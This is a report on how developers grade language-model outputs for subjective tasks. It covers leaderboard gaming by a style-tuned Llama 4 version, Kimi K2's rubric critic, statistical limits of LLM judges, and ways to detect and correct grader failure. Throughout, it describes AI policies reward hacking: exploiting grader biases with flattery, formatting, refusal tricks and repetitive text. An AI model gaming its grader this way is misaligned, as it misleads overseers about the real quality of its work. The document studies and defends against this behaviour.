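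The Llama 4 release shows what kind of answers a crowd can favour. In *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), Meta advertised a leaderboard score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version" of its Maverick model, which put that version in second place. The downloadable version ranked 32nd when it joined the leaderboard a few days later, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). The article adds that neighbouring models' scores often differed very little. Arena, which runs the leaderboard, said Meta should have made clear that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena also released more than 2,000 of the contests, in which the experimental version's answers were consistently longer, more heavily formatted and full of emoticons.

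Meta denied training on test sets, but that is a separate accusation from tuning a model to please voters. It hasn't explained how it made the experimental version, so outsiders can't tell how much of the difference came from a grader, from choosing among private versions, or from something else.

Arena's analyses suggest that style accounted for some of the experimental Llama's success. Arena's standard correction for length and formatting moved the model from second place to fifth. Arena's *Sentiment Control* also used a language model to label each answer's tone. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, and positive tone still helped when the analysis ignored formatting. After a correction for tone, emojis and other style, the experimental Llama fell in the rankings and Claude 3.7 rose. Arena had earlier found that GPT-4o-mini dropped below most leading models after a style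 correction. Like Spangher and colleagues' correction for exposure, these corrections may also remove real quality. Arena acknowledges that it only observed the votes and didn't alter any answers.

Training on the crowd's data can have a similar effect to selecting by its votes. Singh and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on three data mixtures. The version trained without Arena data won 23.5% of its comparisons with a Llama model on Arena-Hard, and the version trained on 70% Arena data won 49.9%. Their scores on a multiple-choice knowledge test were 66.5% and 65.9%. The researchers see this as a sign of overfitting, but practice at answering chat prompts wouldn't necessarily teach a model more facts. Arena objects that an LLM judged the Arena-Hard comparisons instead of people, so the result doesn't show a gain on the leaderboard itself.

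### What developers disclose about their graders

Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, has given one of the more detailed descriptions of a grader for soft tasks. Its Kimi K2 model, from July 2025, is its own judge. The Kimi website describes a system in which the model acts as its own critic and gives feedback based on rubrics. The critic compares the policy's answers in pairs, using three kinds of criteria:

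- **Core criteria** cover clarity and relevance, natural conversation, and a grounded tone without flattery.
- **Prohibitions** are meant to prevent reward hacking. An answer must not open by praising the user or the question, and must not explain why it is a good answer.
- **Specific criteria** come from Moonshot's human annotators, who wrote them for particular kinds of request.

The second prohibition is against the same self-praise that Wang, Hao and colleagues planted as a bias. But Moonshot lets the critic weigh most of the criteria against its own judgment of what is good.

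Moonshot first trained the critic on a mix of public and in-house preference data. During the policy's training, it keeps updating the critic on the policy's latest answers to problems that a program can check. This addresses the risk that a grader becomes outdated as the policy changes. However, the new labels cover tasks such as mathematics and code, and Moonshot assumes that learning from them will also improve the critic's judgment of fiction and advice. The flat results on subjective tests in *WorldPM* give some reason to doubt this.

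Moonshot's evidence is about the finished model, Kimi K2, which scored 85.0% on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, compared with 68.5% for Claude Opus 4. But that benchmark relies on the kind of LLM judge that Liu and colleagues' policy fooled. Blind votes from people are more convincing, and Kimi K2 ranked fifth on Chatbot Arena after more than 3,000 of them, the highest of any open model. Neither result isolates the critic's contribution, because Moonshot doesn't report results for a version trained without it or how often the critic agrees with people.

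Moonshot acknowledges that the rules may make the model sound more certain than it should, because they discourage hedging and reward a single clear recommendation. For someone asking whether to leave a job, that overconfidence could matter more than an opening compliment.

Other developers disclose less. OpenAI lists the kinds of reward signal it uses but doesn't say who supplies the labels behind its primary signal, or how it keeps that signal accurate as the policy changes. Meta describes the order of Llama 4's training stages and reports that it used Llama models as judges to help remove more than half of the training examples as too easy. A final stage of Direct Preference Optimization addressed remaining problems with answer quality. Meta doesn't say whose preferences it used, or how it rewarded the model on tasks without a checkable answer. Moonshot has also become less open, and didn't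 disclose its training data or methods for the later Kimi K2.6.

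## How to tell with few labels whether a grader is failing

Developers who report a grader's accuracy usually report how often it agrees with people. That figure is weak evidence that the grader's scores are right. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that a judge that agrees with people on a share r of a model's outputs can overrate or underrate the model by as much as 1 − r, which happens when all the judge's mistakes go the same way.

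At 85% agreement, a judge can overstate or understate a model's approval rate by up to 15 points. Suppose people would approve 60% of one model's answers and 85% of another's. If the judge wrongly accepts 15% of the first model's answers and wrongly rejects 15% of the second's, it gives them 75% and 70%, which ranks the worse model higher. Only models more than 30 points apart are sure to be ranked correctly. Leading models often differ by a few points, and guaranteeing the right order for two models 2 points apart would take more than 99% agreement on both.

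That is the worst case, and most judges make mistakes in both directions. But a real ranking also changed a lot when Dorner and colleagues replaced the answer key of MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, with the answers of a Llama model that was right 79% of the time. A judge is especially unreliable when the models it scores are better than it is. Suppose several models answer yes-or-no questions, and each gets right everything the judge does and more. The judge marks every additional right answer wrong, so the best model gets the lowest score.

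### Correcting the judge with a few labels

A biased judge is still useful if the developer can measure its bias. A statistical method called prediction-powered inference does this with two sets of outputs from the same model. The judge alone scores a large set of N outputs, while both the judge and a person score a small random set of n outputs. The model's estimated score is then

(average judge score on the N outputs) + (average of human score − judge score on the n outputs)

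The first term is precise because N is large, but it includes the judge's bias. The second term estimates that bias and removes it. For example, suppose a judge approves 70% of 2,000 stories. On another 100 stories, it approves 72 and a reader approves 60. The correction is −12 points, so the estimate is 58%.

To see why this estimate is unbiased, let H be the average score that people would give all of the model's outputs, and let G be the average that the judge would give them. On average, the first term is G and the second is H − G, so they add up to H, however bad the judge is. But the n outputs must be a random sample of the same model's work, so a developer can't use this formula after labeling only the outputs that look suspicious.

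The variance of the estimate is

(variance of judge scores) / N + (variance of human score − judge score) / n

With a large N, precision depends almost entirely on how much the gap between human and judge varies from one output to the next. A judge that is always ten points too generous does no harm, because the correction removes the ten points exactly. An erratic judge can make the estimate less precise than the human labels would be alone. To prevent this, a later version of the method gives the judge a weight, λ:

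(average human score on the n outputs) + λ · (average judge score on the N outputs − average judge score on the n outputs)

When λ = 1, this is the original formula, and when λ = 0, it uses only the human labels. In the example, λ = 0.5 gives 60 + 0.5 · (70 − 72) = 59%. The best λ depends on how closely the judge's scores follow people's, and with it the estimate is never less precise than one from the human labels alone.

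### Why a judge rarely does more than halve the labels

The number of human labels that judge scores can replace depends on the correlation ρ between human and judge scores. Even with unlimited judge scores, n human labels give at most the precision of n/(1 − ρ²) human labels used alone. Dorner and colleagues prove that no unbiased method can exceed this limit for yes-or-no scores on randomly chosen outputs.

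Their main theorem applies when a judge is no better than the model it evaluates. If the judge's agreement with people is at least 50% but no higher than the model's own score, ρ² is at most one half, so the judge can at most halve the number of labels needed, however many outputs it scores.

Suppose people would approve 90% of a model's answers, and the judge agrees with them on about 90% of the answers. The model's score depends on how many answers are bad, and only 10% are. Even if the judge rejects all of those, it also rejects good answers that make up another 10% of the total, so half of its rejections are wrong. With this judge, ρ² is 0.44, and each human label gives as much precision as 1.8 labels would without the judge. A judge that rejected a random 10% of the answers would still agree with people 82% of the time and have no bias, but it wouldn't reduce the number of labels needed.

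The limit applies when judging an answer is about as hard as producing one. If judging is much easier, or if there is plenty of data for training a specialised judge, larger savings are possible. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model could cut the number of labels needed to a quarter.

The savings are modest even for fiction, which looks like an exception because readers can recognise a good story more easily than they can write one. The theorem's condition also fails when two equally good models compete, since each wins half the time and any useful grader agrees with readers more often than that. If a grader's mistakes fall evenly on both models, then ρ = 2r − 1. At 78% agreement, the best result on LitBench, using the grader is equivalent to having about 1.5 times as many labels. Even at 85%, it is equivalent to having slightly less than twice as many.

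Measured savings are no better. On MMLU and on MT-Bench, a test of chatbot answers, Dorner and colleagues found that a judge more than halved the number of labels needed only when it was a leading model and the evaluated model was much weaker. The earlier studies they cite rarely found that a judge increased the effective number of labels by more than 50%.

*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) found smaller savings in machine translation. On five datasets from 2022 and 2023, the best automatic metric for comparing two systems would have saved between 9% and 19% of the human labels. Newer judges may do better. The 95% confidence intervals calculated from one LLM judge's scores alone contained the true difference only about 30% of the time, compared with about 95% with the human correction.

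They also found that having both systems translate the same texts nearly always gave a more precise comparison than using different texts. With small samples, the usual significance test could give too many false positives. A permutation test, which randomly reverses the signs of the differences to see what chance would produce, was more reliable.

### How many labels to buy

Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, turns this reasoning into a way to plan a study. Suppose a developer wants the precision of n* human ratings, and the judge's scores explain a share R² of the variance in people's ratings. If the judge scores N outputs in total, the number that people must also rate is

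n = n*(1 − R²) / (1 − R² · n*/N)

In Kim's example, the target is 200 ratings and the judge explains 70% of the variance. With 2,000 judge scores, n = 60 / 0.93, or 65 labels. More judge scores hardly help, because n can never fall below n*(1 − R²), which is 60. The other rows apply the same formula to weaker judges:

| Variance the judge explains | Labels needed with 2,000 judge scores | Labels needed with unlimited judge scores |
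|---|---|---|
| 15% | 173 | 170 |
| 31% | 143 | 138 |
| 50% | 106 | 100 |
| 70% | 65 | 60 |

The best translation metrics were near the first row, and a grader with 78% agreement and evenly spread mistakes would be in the second. The third row is the limit for a judge no better than the model it evaluates, so Kim's example needs an unusually good judge. The target is also modest, because 200 yes-or-no ratings have a margin of error of about 7 points, enough to detect a large decline but not a small one.

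Labelling a larger share of outputs where the judge is weak helps, but it saves few labels compared with labelling all outputs at the same rate. Kim considers 1,000 outputs in two equal groups, with a judge that explains 80% of the variance in one group and 30% in the other. The most efficient split takes 33 labels from the first group and 61 from the second, 94 in total, while equal rates need about 101 for the same precision. A plan that labels mostly the first group needs 195. The largest saving over equal rates in Kim's comparisons was 12.9%. If the rates do differ, the developer has to give each label more weight the less likely its output was to be chosen, or the estimate will be biased.

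*Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (Xu and Sun, 2026) proposes ignoring the judge's scores where they are uninformative. Suppose a judge agrees with readers about realistic stories but tends to prefer the surreal stories that readers dislike. The two patterns can cancel out, leaving no overall correlation, so the best λ is zero and the judge saves no labels. Using its scores only on realistic stories saves some. The estimate remains unbiased as long as the developer applies the same filter to labelled and unlabelled stories.

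A developer can also choose each comparison based on the results so far, as leaderboards do. Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026) prove in *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* that some of these choices must stay random unless the judge is perfect. Even with that randomness, their method cut evaluation costs by up to 53% in simulations.

### Why old labels mislead

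All these plans rely on an estimate of how good the grader is, usually from a small pilot study. Kim warns that a pilot can overestimate R², and a policy in training makes this worse because it learns to write text that the grader scores wrongly. If the grader explains 70% of the variance in the pilot but only 30% later, the 65 labels give the precision of about 92 ratings instead of 200. The resulting estimate is still unbiased if the labels are on the policy's current outputs, but it may be biased if the developer reuses the pilot's labels to save money.

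Correcting a judge's scores with labels from only one of the models being compared can make the error worse. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared a Gemma model with a Qwen model on biology questions that had an answer key, so their true accuracy was known. Gemma was 5 points more accurate, but the raw scores from the judge, Mistral Large, put it 13 points behind. A standard correction using labels from only one of the models put Gemma 33 points behind, with a confidence interval that excluded zero.

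The judge was far worse at marking Gemma's answers than Qwen's. Fiedler measured this by adding the share of right answers the judge accepts to the share of wrong answers it rejects, then subtracting 1, so a useless judge scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1. This judge scored 0.38 on Qwen's answers and 0.09 on Gemma's. The correction assumes the judge is equally good on both models and divides by this score, so a low score magnifies the effect of any difference in the judge's accuracy. Prediction-powered inference with new labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead, although it estimated the lead at 15 points.

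After enough training, a policy is effectively a new model, so a correction measured on last month's outputs may be as wrong for this month's as one measured on Qwen's outputs would be for Gemma's.

### Signs of failure and cheap ways to check them

To check whether a rising training score reflects better work, the developer can save copies of the policy at intervals and have the newest copy and an older one answer the same new prompts. People choose between the answers without knowing which copy wrote which. A hundred comparisons have a margin of error of about 10 points and cost $100 to $1,000 at Lambert's prices. If the grader scores the newer copy's answers higher 80% of the time but people prefer them only 52% of the time, most of the recent rise in score probably did not come from better work.

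The comparisons where people and the grader disagree are the most informative. Suppose there are 20 of these, and the grader picked the newer copy in 15. If the grader's overall win rate were right, the grader would pick the newer copy in 15 or more of them only about 2% of the time. This tests whether the grader's mistakes favour one copy, which an agreement rate doesn't measure.

Reading some of the outputs takes even less work. If a policy uses a trick in one output out of ten, a random sample of 29 has a 95% chance of including at least one example. The refusal trick that Liu and colleagues found was in every output they checked, so reading one would have been enough to see it.

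If the grader uses a rubric, a developer can start without human labels by tracking unearned credit, as Mahmoud and colleagues did. This is the share of newly met criteria that a stronger judge rejects. The stronger judge makes mistakes too, so a steady rise in this share is more worrying than a constant level. An expert can then settle a few dozen of the disputed criteria. It also helps to have the expert check some undisputed criteria, because a trick that works on both judges won't cause a dispute.

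A program can catch repetition, such as the shared opening line in Raychev and colleagues' stories, by counting repeated openings and phrases in answers to different prompts and comparing the counts with the starting model's. This takes almost no compute, but it will miss a plot that recurs in different words. One person could look for recurring plots by reading twenty stories in a sitting and noting what repeats.

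Agreement between the grader and people may also fall on the newest outputs. To detect this, the developer has to record which version of the policy wrote each labelled output and calculate agreement for each version. With 100 labels per version, only a large fall, such as from 78% to 65%, stands out from chance. Agreement can also fall because training has made the policy's answers about equally good, so that people find them harder to rank too. Having two people label the same 50 pairs helps to tell these cases apart. If they still agree with each other as often as before, the grader has probably become worse.

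Finally, if crowd workers' ratings rise over several copies of the policy while experts' ratings of the same outputs stay flat, the policy may have learned to impress people who read quickly, as in Wen and colleagues' experiment. Dorner and colleagues say their results apply to poorly instructed crowd workers as well as to LLM judges, so a developer can treat crowd ratings as the cheap score and correct them with a few expert ratings. Experts should clearly set the standard for medical advice, but the crowd may be the audience a developer wants to please with popular fiction, in which case disagreement with editors might not be a failure.

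### Relabelling as the policy changes

These checks can show that a grader has stopped working, but they don't fix it. The usual fix is to have people label the policy's latest outputs, retrain the grader, and continue training the policy. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) credits this approach to a 2022 paper by Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, who used it because their reward model had seen too few high-scoring answers to judge them well. Stiennon and colleagues had already collected some labels on their trained policies' summaries in 2020.

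Wolf and colleagues tested four rounds of repeated labelling and training. In each round, a 7-billion-parameter gold judge labelled pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions. They trained a small reward model on those labels, then trained a 410-million-parameter policy against the reward model. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the policy reached a KL divergence of around 200 from its starting point. By the fourth round, the score stayed positive even at high divergences. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

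Training the reward model on the labels from every round so far gave the best results. But the fourth round also beat the first when the reward model was trained on only the newest 1,000 labels, so fresh labels helped even when their number didn't increase.

Results also depended on where each round started, and resetting the policy to the starting model every time worked best. When training instead continued from the previous round's policy, the policy over-optimised again in the second round and never recovered, with average gold scores at or below zero in the third and fourth. A developer who discovers reward hacking should probably go back to a copy of the policy from before it began, since a better grader may not undo the damage. These experiments used very small models and simulated labels, and larger reward models made it easier to continue from the previous round's policy.

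Asghari and colleagues update the reward model after every 64 comparisons instead of retraining it from scratch each round. Earlier methods of this kind tended to collapse after a while. Adding a small positive constant to every training signal prevented the collapse without slowing learning.

Relabelling costs recur for as long as training continues. Four rounds of 1,000 comparisons would cost $4,000 to $40,000 at Lambert's prices, and the next model needs its own labels. Labels used to train the grader can't test it fairly, so each round also needs a separate random sample for checking.

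To reduce labeling costs, *AERO* (Singhal and Huang, 2026) trains several reward models together and buys human labels only for cases where the models disagree. It uses the models' shared answer as the label for the rest. This should save money on easy cases, but no person will check a mistake that all the models make. Having people label a small random sample of the cases where the models agree would guard against this.

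### Errors that the labellers share

Comparing a grader with human labels can't reveal a mistake that the labellers also make. Kim takes human ratings as the standard and acknowledges that the method doesn't deal with unreliable raters. Prediction-powered inference gives an unbiased estimate of the average rating people would give, not of the quality of the work. If readers and the grader both overrate confident advice by ten points, the difference between their scores is zero and the correction removes none of the error. More labels would only make the developer more confident in the inflated estimate.

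Experts who don't share the mistake might catch it, and so might the same readers with more time. For advice, the developer could also ask people a few months later whether they took it and what happened. This is slow, and most people probably won't reply, but the answers don't depend on how convincing the advice sounded at first.
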